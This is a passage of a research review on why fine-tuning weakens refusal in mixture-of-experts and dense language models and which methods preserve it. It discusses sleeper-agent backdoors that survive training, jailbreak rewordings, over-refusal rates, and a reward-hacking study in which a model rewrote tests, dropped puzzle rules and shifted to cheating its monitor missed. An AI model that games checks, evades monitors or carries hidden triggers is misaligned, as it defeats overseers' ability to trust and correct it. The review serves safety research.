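Kim and colleagues gave the original OLMoE a harmfulness score of 0, while Marbut and colleagues found that it answered 64% of JailbreakBench requests without a system prompt and 35% to 52% with a safety prompt. The two studies used different prompts and judges, so comparisons within one study are more reliable than the absolute scores.

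The correlation doesn't prove that drift causes harmful answers. Any two quantities that change steadily during training will be correlated, and successive checkpoints of one run are not independent observations, so even a very small p-value means little.

Routing drift may also have been a side effect of fine-tuning rather than the cause of weaker refusal. Kim and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices added to some of them. They added these matrices only to the attention steps, so the routers and experts could not change. Routing drifted because attention passed on different vectors, which the routers scored differently. But the same altered vectors also entered the experts and all the later layers, where they could have weakened refusal directly.

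### Penalising the drift

To test whether preventing drift would preserve refusal, Kim and colleagues added a penalty during fine-tuning:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{|D_h|\,|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{x \in D_h}\ \sum_{l \in \mathcal{M}} D_{\text{KL}}\Big(p^{(l)}(x;\tau)\ \Big\|\ q^{(l)}(x;\tau)\Big)$$

This is the drift averaged over a set $D_h$ of 100 harmful requests and over the set $\mathcal{M}$ of MoE layers. A low softmax temperature $\tau$ concentrates the penalty on the highest-scoring experts. Computing the penalty requires only the requests and the original model's routing probabilities for them, not examples of refusals. By default, the researchers applied it once per pass through the training data, which added about 2% to the training time.

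Without the penalty, the mixture of summaries and harmful examples raised OLMoE's harmfulness score from 0 to 62. With the penalty, the score was 5, and the quality of the model's summaries hardly changed (48.9 compared with 49.3 on a measure of word overlap). The penalty worked least well when OLMoE learned to write database queries, where it lowered the score from 64 to 17.

The researchers then fine-tuned five larger models on 500 harmful examples with no ordinary data mixed in:

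| Model | Total parameters | Harmfulness before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 2 | 84 | 7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 31 billion | 1 | 67 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 42 billion | 2 | 83 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 7 | 79 | 3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 141 billion | 7 | 78 | 8 |

The penalty also lowered the score from 58 to 2 when training updated all of OLMoE's weights, including the experts. Drift was largest in the upper layers, and penalising only the upper half of the network worked about as well as penalising all of it.

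This is much stronger evidence than the correlation, because the researchers deliberately reduced drift and harmfulness fell. But the penalty affects more than routing. In the LoRA runs, only the attention matrices could change, so the penalty worked by making harmful requests produce vectors that the routers scored as before. In a layer with 64 experts, matching all the routing probabilities constrains these vectors in up to 63 directions. Those constraints could preserve refusal even if the choice of experts made no difference.

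The penalty also did more than restore the original routing. Llama 4 Scout's harmfulness score ended up lower than before fine-tuning, and Qwen1.5-MoE's fell from 3 to 0. Kim and colleagues found that, on harmful requests, the penalised models gave their top-ranked experts more weight than the original models had. The researchers treat these experts as the safety-critical ones, although some may simply process the end of any request.

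A more direct test would route harmful requests in the fine-tuned model through the experts that the original model selected, with no further training, and check whether refusals returned. The reverse test would impose the fine-tuned model's routing on the original model and check whether it refused less often.

An MoE model can also lose its safety behaviour without drift. Zhang and Li (2026) report in *RASET* that this behaviour can change with little change in routing, which mostly follows the topic of a request in the models they studied. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* that safety training can appear to work when it has changed the routing without repairing the experts.

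### How refusal erodes without a router

Refusal also erodes in dense models, which have no routing to drift. By 2023, researchers had reported that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmful data could remove a model's safeguards and that even ordinary data could weaken them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues report that later defences have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of deliberately harmful fine-tuning.

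Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusal just as fast. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 general instruction examples, which took about 25 steps. The share of harmful requests the model answered unsafely rose from 6% to 75%. In a copy first trained on about 10,000 extra safety examples, the share still rose from 0% to 60%. General ability fell too, but less, with the original model's MMLU score dropping from 69 to 55. With LoRA, the share of unsafe answers was only 2% after 100 examples but reached 45% after 5,000.

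Earlier researchers attributed the damage to safety to a minority of fine-tuning examples whose gradients conflict with it. Guo and colleagues found that these examples explain only part of the damage. When they fine-tuned the original model on the 100 examples with the least conflict by one measure, it still gave unsafe answers to 53% of harmful requests, compared with 76% for a random selection.

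They argue that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harm intact but breaks its connection to the output. To examine this, they converted the vectors at intermediate layers into word predictions, as if each layer were the last. After fine-tuning, words of refusal still gained strength from layer to layer, but words of compliance gained more. Refusal was also easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, ten safety examples brought the share of unsafe answers back to 0%. In the copy with the most safety training, starting each answer with an apology lowered that share from 60% to 2%.

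Their causal test gives little evidence about where in the network the damage occurred. They copied the final layer's vector, at the position where the answer begins, from the original model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal over compliance. But only a normalisation step and the output matrix come after that vector, so it almost completely determines the first word. Copying it would restore most of the preference wherever the damage had occurred.

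Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, provide better evidence that recognition of harmful requests survives fine-tuning. They fine-tuned eight chat models, seven dense and one MoE, on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. General instruction data usually had this effect, while mathematics and medical questions usually did not.

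For each original model, the researchers trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers that distinguish harmful from harmless requests using the model's internal vectors. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. They did this at two positions: the last token of the request, and the last of the formatting tokens that separate the request from the answer. They measured how well a probe separates the two kinds of request by

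$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}$$

where each $\mu$ is the probe's average score for that kind of request and $\sigma$ is the typical spread of scores within each kind. Dividing a fine-tuned version's $d'$ by the original model's gives the share of the separation that remains. These are the medians:

| Position | Versions that kept refusal | Versions with weakened refusal |
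|---|---|---|
| End of the request | 101% | 103% |
| Just before the answer | 87% | 38% |

At the end of the request, at least 97% of the separation between harmful and harmless requests remained in every version, including one that answered 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the scores of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless ones, and they tended to move further in versions whose refusals had weakened more (a rank correlation of −0.87). Individual requests showed the same pattern. On a scale where the original model's harmless requests average 0 and its harmful ones average 1, harmful requests that the weakened models answered were at 0.39, while those they still refused were at 0.62.

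The internal change also came early. In runs that ended with weakened refusal, the separation just before the answer fell by half in the first 25 of 200 steps. By then, the share of harmful requests the models answered had risen by only 9 of an eventual 22 percentage points.

A probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. The separation was less robust on requests from other sources, where the weakened versions kept 84% of it at the end of the request. Fine-tuning also disturbs the position just before the answer more generally, since a probe for request length lost separation there too, although its losses followed the loss of refusal much less closely.

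The MoE model in this study, Qwen3-30B-A3B, showed the same pattern as the dense models, and its fine-tuning also changed only the attention steps. Much of the erosion that Kim and colleagues observed could therefore come from a process that dense and MoE models share. Routing drift could be a by-product of that process or an additional cause of the erosion.

It is still hard to predict which harmless data will weaken refusal. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, substantially weakened refusal in two dense models, including Llama-3.1-8B. But Cao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B still answered at most 1.4% of harmful requests after training on the same dataset. Both studies used LoRA, so the difference presumably comes from other training settings or from how they measured refusal.

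### Trained behaviours that survive

Some trained behaviours last much longer than refusal. The best known are backdoors, which a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) reported that deliberately implanted backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which searches for bad behaviour and trains against it. They persisted most in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour without removing it.

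A later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, found that whether a backdoor survives further training depends heavily on the details. The researchers implanted a backdoor in five Llama models, three with 70 billion parameters and two with eight billion. When the trigger appeared, the model repeated a hostile phrase instead of answering. Further training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model and failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like a pirate completely or mostly removed it from four of the five, but also reduced the models' general abilities.

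The pirate training apparently suppressed the backdoor instead of erasing it, because the behaviour returned when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in ordinary training and came back later in the same run. Someone who tested the model's behaviour at only one checkpoint could therefore wrongly conclude that the backdoor was permanently gone. Tripling the learning rate cut the number of steps pirate training took by more than a factor of ten.

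Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, examined what happens when training adds a second backdoor on top of the first. In 115 experiments with an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The others survived in some form. In 19 cases the old trigger set off the new behaviour, in 10 the old behaviour partly survived, and in 15 it survived fully. (These counts fit the percentage only if the total was about 100.)

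The researchers then trained the model to behave normally when given the new trigger. This also removed almost all the remaining original backdoors, although the training never used their triggers. But they still found traces of the original trigger in the intermediate layers of a model that behaved normally again, so, as with refusal, the model still detected the input after it had stopped acting on it.

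Backdoors don't always last, however. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes harmless fine-tuning that erased the behaviour researchers had installed in a model but preserved its capabilities. The replication of *Sleeper Agents* also tested three backdoored models from other groups, and ordinary training removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability.

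Backdoors can outlast refusal, possibly because ordinary training data rarely contains anything like the trigger, so little of the training affects the response to it. But harmful requests look much like the ordinary instructions in a fine-tuning set, where the correct response is always to comply. Pirate training fits this explanation because it changes the model's style on every input, including those with the trigger. The amount of training may also matter, since the replication found that backdoors with more training generally lasted longer. If both explanations are right, extensive training would help a safeguard last, and so would having it respond to inputs unlike those in later data. Developers can control only the training, because they can't choose what harmful requests look like.

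### Bypassing, overwriting and starvation

Bypassing is the best-supported explanation for lost refusal. The probe results and the quick recoveries suggest that a fine-tuned model still encodes whether a request is harmful but no longer uses that information to refuse. The drift penalty suggests that rerouting may also contribute in MoE models, though only the forced-routing test could confirm it.

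Overwriting is harder to rule out because refusal has at least two stages. Fine-tuning could preserve the recognition of harm but overwrite the computation that turns it into a refusal. Cao and colleagues found some sign of this. New probes trained on the fine-tuned models recovered only 67% of the original separation just before the answer, so some of the information there had weakened and not just changed form. Recovery after ten safety examples doesn't show whether the old connection survived, since a model that still recognises harm could either revive that connection or quickly learn a new one.

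Overwriting is clearer with backdoors. When an old trigger sets off a new behaviour, training has replaced the original response but kept the recognition of the trigger. Similarly, the small transformer studied by Singh and colleagues reused its second-layer heads for a different strategy. No study described here has shown that fine-tuning overwrote a safety-critical expert. Fine-tuning could not have done so in Kim and colleagues' LoRA experiments, because the experts' weights were frozen.

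Starvation and hidden collapse are possible for safety modules, but these experiments provide no evidence of either. The models also lost refusal much too fast for shrinking weights to explain it. In Guo and colleagues' 25-step run, a typical weight decay of 0.1 would have reduced an idle weight by only about 0.01%, whereas the experts in Jin and colleagues' study shrank over tens of thousands of steps. To test whether safety modules decline in this way, researchers would have to track the load and weights of safety-critical experts, and the effect of masking them, through long continued training with few harmful requests.

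## Tests of methods that keep a component in use

A method that prevents one way of losing influence may not prevent others. Most of the methods below come from work on preserving general abilities, so only some of the tests measured safety, and even fewer measured it after further training.

### Holding the routing steady

Developers who fine-tune an MoE model can keep the load-balancing loss from pretraining, drop it, or stop training the router altogether. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Router Prior Bias*, tested an intermediate option, which pulls the router towards its original preferences but still lets it learn. They first run each training example through the original model and record the average probability $\pi_e$ that the router gives expert $e$, separately for the question and the answer. During fine-tuning, they add a bias to the router's score $z_e$:

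$$z'_e = z_e + \beta\Big(\ln \pi_e - \frac{1}{E}\sum_{j=1}^{E} \ln \pi_j\Big)$$

Here $E$ is the number of experts in the layer and $\beta$ sets the strength of the bias. The researchers keep each $\pi_e$ between 0.05 times and 5 times an even share, so any two differ by at most a factor of 100, and the bias can change the gap between two experts' scores by at most $\beta \ln 100$, or about $4.6\beta$. If a token's own scores favour one expert over another by more than that, the bias cannot change which expert scores higher. They remove the bias after training.

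They tested the method on Moonlight-16B-A3B, a model with 64 routed experts per layer and six active, using 20,000 examples of either mathematics or programming and three random seeds:

| Training data | Method | Accuracy in the trained subject | Accuracy in other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | No balancing | 29.44 | 15.65 |
| Mathematics | Balancing loss | 31.91 | 14.97 |
| Mathematics | Router Prior Bias | 45.77 | 19.53 |
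| Programming | No balancing | 28.34 | 35.83 |
| Programming | Balancing loss | 30.73 | 35.56 |
| Programming | Router Prior Bias | 41.37 | 38.70 |

The form of the bias made little difference. A simple penalty on the squared distance between the router's current and original weights worked about as well, as did two penalties on the router's outputs. After training on mathematics, the four methods averaged 27.2 to 28.3 over all tests, compared with 20.3 without balancing and 20.6 with the balancing loss.

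However, constraining the routing too strictly was harmful. In one comparison, the researchers shuffled the recorded preferences among experts that often work together. The average was 27.2 when they applied the shuffled preferences as a bias, but 18.8 when they used them to dictate which experts processed each question or answer.

The advantage over plain fine-tuning also depended on the model. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, Lee and colleagues found no clear difference on mathematics (57.6 with the bias and 57.0 without), and plain fine-tuning did slightly better on programming. The balancing loss gave the lowest average in every comparison on this second model, although the gap on programming was within the noise. The evidence against reapplying a balancing loss is therefore stronger than the evidence for anchoring the router.

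It is also unclear whether anchoring keeps experts in their old roles. On held-out programming text, the model trained with the bias matched 48.1% of the original expert selections, and the plainly fine-tuned model matched 48.2%, so the benefit evidently did not come from sending tokens to their old experts after training. Lee and colleagues suggest that the bias may shield experts from training on unfamiliar tokens, which would reduce overwriting, but they did not measure this. Their tests covered mathematics, programming, knowledge and reasoning, but not refusal.

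Freezing the router is simpler, and Lee and colleagues report that the fine-tuning library Unsloth does this by default. But a frozen router's selections can still change, as they did in the LoRA runs of Kim and colleagues. The experts can also still change, so freezing the router doesn't directly protect against overwriting.

Chu, Pai and Ma (2026), in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, froze the router of an MoE model with 500 million active parameters and trained the rest on 500 million tokens of books, mathematics, code or German. A dense model with one billion parameters learned about as much from the same data but forgot 21% more, measured by the rise in loss on the original data. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in forgetting to the frozen router. Replacing a quarter of the new tokens with old ones reduced forgetting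 much more, by about 70%, but also reduced the improvement on the new subject by about 6%.

*DenseMixer* instead gives the router more information. During training, it also runs the experts that the router did not select, which requires one extra forward pass through them, and uses their outputs to estimate the router's gradient more precisely. The paper reports better results than conventional fine-tuning on models of 7, 14 and 30 billion parameters. In principle, the method could help a neglected but useful expert, because the router's gradient would partly reflect what that expert could contribute.

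### Safety training that reroutes requests

Holding the routing steady assumes that the original routing leads to safe behaviour. Liang and colleagues studied requests for which it does not, namely harmful requests reworded to get past a model's safeguards. They trained all the weights of OLMoE to refuse these requests, then forced the trained model to use the original model's expert selections while it read them. The table gives the percentage of safe responses:

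| Type of rewording | Original model | Ordinary safety training | With original routing | Liang and colleagues' method | With original routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered text | 47 | 99 | 61 | 100 | 94 |
| Fictional framing | 10 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 96 |
| Persuasion | 24 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 96 |

Restoring the original routing removed between half and three-quarters of the improvement from ordinary safety training. Mixtral lost a similar amount, about 40 percentage points. Much of the improvement had come from sending the requests to different experts, while the experts that had produced the unsafe answers were only partly repaired. A safeguard that depends on rerouting is fragile because later training could shift the routing again.

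Their own method first looks for the experts that successful rewordings reach unusually often. For each expert $e$, they compute

$$\Delta_e = P(e \text{ active} \mid \text{reworded request}) - P(e \text{ active} \mid \text{plain request})$$

using pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the reworded one. An expert active on 30% of the reworded requests and 10% of the plain ones has a $\Delta_e$ of 0.2. The researchers treat the highest-scoring 10% to 15% of experts as safety-critical. This differs from the approach in *SAFEx*, since it finds experts associated with failures of refusal, not experts whose removal weakens refusal.

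Training then alternates between two steps. The researchers first train only the selected experts to refuse the reworded requests, keeping the router fixed. They then keep all the experts fixed and train the router to treat reworded requests like the plain versions. After three rounds covering all three types of rewording, OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B gave safe responses to 98% to 100% of the reworded requests. Finding the experts took about 20 minutes on one GPU for OLMoE and 1.5 hours for Qwen3, and each round of training took less than ten minutes on four GPUs.

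The models also more often refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The refusal rate rose from 17% to 24% in OLMoE and from 5% to 24% in Qwen3. Ordinary safety training raised Qwen3's rate much further, to between 50% and 97%. The repair was also less effective in longer conversations. When an automated attacker adapted its approach over several turns, responses were safe only about half the time with a version of the method designed for conversations.

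The routing test somewhat favours this method because training with a fixed router and then a consistency penalty keeps routing close to the original, so forcing the original selections changes little. In the ordinarily trained models, routing had moved five to nine times as far. Some of their loss could therefore come from the disruption of switching experts, and not only from unrepaired experts.

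It is also doubtful that the selected experts are uniquely responsible for safety. Restoring their original weights cut safe responses from 100% to 31%, while restoring the same number of random experts cut them only to 92%. But the method had trained only the selected experts, so most of the random ones had no changes to undo. When Liang and colleagues trained random experts instead, the models became just as safe on the type of rewording used in training but refused harmless requests at least 22 percentage points more often. Choosing the experts carefully seems to limit side effects more than it improves refusal.

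Part of the selection may be noise. Within individual batches, 86% to 96% of the selected experts were in OLMoE's first four layers. But when the researchers averaged the differences over many batches, the top experts were spread almost evenly across all 16 layers.

Liang and colleagues also found that Kim and colleagues' drift penalty gave little protection against reworded requests, though its purpose is instead to preserve existing refusals during later fine-tuning. Liang and colleagues did not fine-tune their repaired models on unrelated data, so it is unknown whether the repair would last.

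### Spreading refusal across more experts

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, try to make refusal less dependent on a few experts by training additional ones to refuse. They rank the experts by how often they are active on a mixture of safety and general examples, and give each one a cost:

$$C(f) = \frac{1}{(f+s)(100-f)^2}$$

Here $f$ is the expert's position in the ranking, from 0 for the most used to 100 for the least used, and $s$ is 20 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The cost is lowest about a fifth of the way down the ranking. It is 1.3 times that minimum for the most used expert and 23 times that minimum for an expert 90% of the way down.

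In preliminary tests, retraining the least used experts did the most damage to general abilities. Sun and colleagues support this with a theorem, but it assumes that the loss becomes more sensitive to an expert's weights faster than the expert's use declines, which is most of what the theorem is meant to establish. According to a second theorem, the minimum change in the router's weights needed to bring back a rarely used expert is proportional to $1/\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the expert's current probability. Reducing $p$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises this minimum tenfold. Like the slow recovery in Xu and colleagues' theory, this suggests that a rarely used expert is a poor place for a safeguard.

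MESA combines the costs with each expert's original frequency of use, and selects 15% of the experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 10% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. It then trains these experts and the router on 30,000 examples, half of them about safety. For a harmful request, the router's target probability for expert $i$ is

$$\pi_i = \frac{p_i\,e^{-C_i/\epsilon}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{-C_j/\epsilon}}$$

where $p_i$ is the original probability and $\epsilon$ controls how strongly the costs affect the routing. For ordinary text, all the costs are set to zero, and the target is the original routing.

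The results below give the percentage of safe responses on WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial requests, and accuracy on the mathematics test GSM8K:

| | DeepSeek, safe | DeepSeek, mathematics | Qwen3, safe | Qwen3, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.4 | 56.0 | 75.3 | 96.7 |
| Ordinary safety training | 77.7 | 16.2 | 95.0 | 65.6 |
| *SAFEx* repair | 64.0 | 63.5 | 96.4 | 96.1 |
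| MESA | 90.9 | 66.1 | 97.7 | 96.4 |

MESA had the best combination of safety and mathematics scores on both models. However, it lowered Qwen3's accuracy from 75.6% to 69.4% on a programming test and from 54.0% to 49.5% on difficult science questions. Constraining the router was essential. When the researchers trained the selected experts and the router without the constraint, Qwen3 scored only 49.2% on mathematics.

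To test whether safety had become less concentrated, Sun and colleagues disabled the five or ten experts most active on harmful requests. In most settings, MESA's models remained safer than the original models and those repaired with the *SAFEx* method. This is direct evidence that the model can lose a few important experts with less damage. But the test left the other experts intact, whereas fine-tuning could weaken many at once. Sun and colleagues did not test their models after later training.

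*SEAL* (2026) focuses instead on the shared expert, which processes every token. The router therefore cannot send it fewer tokens or route harmful requests around it. But the shared expert also trains on every token of any later dataset, so it may be more likely to be overwritten than a routed expert. Later layers could also stop using its output.

### Adding experts and reserving parameters

Developers can also leave existing experts largely unchanged and add new ones for new material. *LEGO* steers tokens from a new subject towards added experts and limits how far the weights of existing experts move from the previous checkpoint. It reports a better balance between learning new material and retaining old material. *Grow-on-Demand* limits the model's growth by reusing experts for similar tasks and adding small LoRA experts only when necessary, without replaying old data.

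These methods protect against overwriting, but adding experts can cause bypassing. *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the router may start sending inputs from old classes to the new experts. *On Token's Dilemma* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on images and text forget even when their old experts are frozen.

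Explicitly training the router to use the old experts may not be enough either. *Less, but Better* (2025) teaches a model new languages by freezing its original feed-forward networks and adding new experts beside them. A second stage trains the router to send tokens in the old languages to the original networks, but performance in those languages still declines noticeably. All these methods aim to preserve knowledge of subjects, tasks or languages. To preserve refusal, the router would have to detect harmful requests and send them to the right expert, even when they concern new subjects.

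Gradient routing controls which parameters learn from which examples, so it can confine a behaviour to a chosen part of the network. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used it on reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward by cheating. They froze the original model and added two small groups of neurons to every feed-forward network, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter. An automatic monitor flagged responses in which it detected cheating. The two adapters then received different gradients:

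$$g_{\text{retain}} = \nabla(\ell_{\text{unflagged}} + \ell_{\text{anchor}}), \qquad g_{\text{forget}} = \nabla(\ell_{\text{unflagged}} + 2\,\ell_{\text{flagged}})$$

Each $\ell$ is the training loss on one group of responses, so flagged responses change only the forget adapter. The anchor responses come from a separate task that offers no opportunity to cheat, and the model produces them with the forget adapter switched off. Developers delete the forget adapter at the end, so this trains the model in the form they will use. AdamW divides by the size of the gradient, which would normally cancel much of the doubling, so the researchers estimated that size as if they had not routed the gradients.

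The researchers tested the method by training an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on number puzzles. The model could cheat by rewriting the test that checked its answer, removing a rule, or substituting an easier puzzle, but the monitor detected only the first. When the researchers penalised the cheating it detected, the model stopped rewriting the test and instead removed a rule on about 26% of puzzles.

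With gradient routing, the complete model cheated in the detected way on up to 38% of puzzles. Deleting the forget adapter reduced cheating of every kind to almost zero. When tested on a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model then solved about 16 percentage points more than before this training. When Ward and colleagues trained both adapters without routing the gradients and deleted one, the model still cheated on about 22% of puzzles, so deletion alone did not explain the result.

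Something like gradient starvation may explain why the undetected kinds of cheating did not develop. Once the forget adapter can earn the reward by cheating in one way, the training signal for learning another is weaker. In a larger test, Ward and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded programming work that included cheating. After they deleted the forget adapter, the model never cheated, even when prompts encouraged it, and solved as many problems as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

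*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) presents a method that moves hazardous knowledge into experts that developers can remove. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where random guessing scores 25%, the method lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy from 83.2% to 32.4%. Its score on MMLU fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. An existing method called RMU lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on the biology test only to 44.1%, but did not lower its MMLU score. On Gemma 4, RMU did slightly better than the new method on both tests.

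Both studies put something unwanted into parameters that developers then delete. To protect a safeguard, developers would instead train refusal into reserved parameters and freeze them before later training. Freezing would prevent overwriting, but the rest of the network could still learn to ignore those parameters. Concentrating refusal in one place would also make it easier to lose all at once, a weakness that MESA is meant to remove.

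### Freezing weights and mixing in safety examples

In a dense model, which has no router to control, developers can restrict which weights change or choose which examples the model learns from. *Localizing Safety Alignment* found that the feed-forward weights carried most of the refusal behaviour. This suggests freezing those weights, which would stop training from overwriting them directly.

Freezing experts might not preserve refusal, since Kim and colleagues' models became less safe even with every expert frozen. A dense model could bypass frozen weights in a similar way. A frozen network's output changes if attention passes it different vectors, and trainable layers above it can learn to ignore that output. Freezing more weights would reduce this risk but also limit what the model can learn.

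Mixing examples of refusal into later training protects the refusal behaviour, whichever part of the network produces it. While the model already gets these examples right, they supply little gradient, as in gradient starvation. They supply more as refusal weakens.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, extensive safety training before fine-tuning failed to protect a dense model, but a few safety examples after fine-tuning restored refusal in another copy. Timing may matter so much because the earlier training could not repair damage that had not yet happened. For MoE models, *MoE-RBench* (2024) reports that mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data lowered harmfulness scores compared with training without them.

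Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment*, instead give more weight to training examples that make the dataset as a whole resemble a trusted safe set, and less to those that make it resemble a harmful one. They report a better balance of safety and performance than earlier methods across several model families. But choosing among ordinary examples may have limited effect, since even those that conflicted least with safety weakened refusal in *When Safety Routing Breaks*.

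Safety examples are easy to add, but they protect only the behaviours they include. Adding refusals about weapons, for example, might do little to preserve a model's honesty about its own mistakes. Too many refusals can also make a model reject harmless requests, as happened when Liang and colleagues trained all the weights on refusals.

### Why staying active is not enough

Load balancing counters starvation by responding to how many tokens each expert receives, but it does not respond to what those tokens contain. Suppose an expert helps with refusals, and a developer fine-tunes the model only on recipes. Balancing can keep the expert at its fair share of tokens, but all of those tokens will train it on recipes. Without balancing, the expert might have gone unused and kept more of its old function.

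An expert's load reveals little about its function. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the shares of tokens going to each expert changed from the original model's by a similar amount with the balancing loss, with Router Prior Bias and with neither, yet accuracy in mathematics ranged from 29% to 46%. Hidden collapse can also leave an expert's load unchanged. Developers therefore have to test the function they want to keep, such as refusing harmful requests, as well as the activity of the expert that supports it.

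The table matches the methods to the losses they address. Its last column covers tests of safety during or after training for another purpose.

| Way of losing influence | Methods that address it | Strength of the evidence | Safety tested through later training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starvation | Balancing rules, especially an accumulating bias | Strong: controlled runs reduced dead experts from about 16% to none | No |
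| Hidden collapse | Temporary early-layer loss; optimiser changes | Limited: the extra loss helped in one large model, while optimiser changes restored the size of weights but not their influence | No |
| Overwriting | Replay of old text; safety examples; limits on changes to existing experts | Strong for replay and general knowledge; moderate for safety examples; limited for the other methods | Yes, for safety examples |
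| Bypassing | Penalty on routing drift; expert repair with fixed routing | Moderate: the penalty preserved refusal in several models but affects more than routing; the repair survived a return to the original routing | Yes, for the drift penalty |
| Loss of a few safety-critical experts by any route | Spreading refusal across more experts | Moderate: two models withstood masking better | No |
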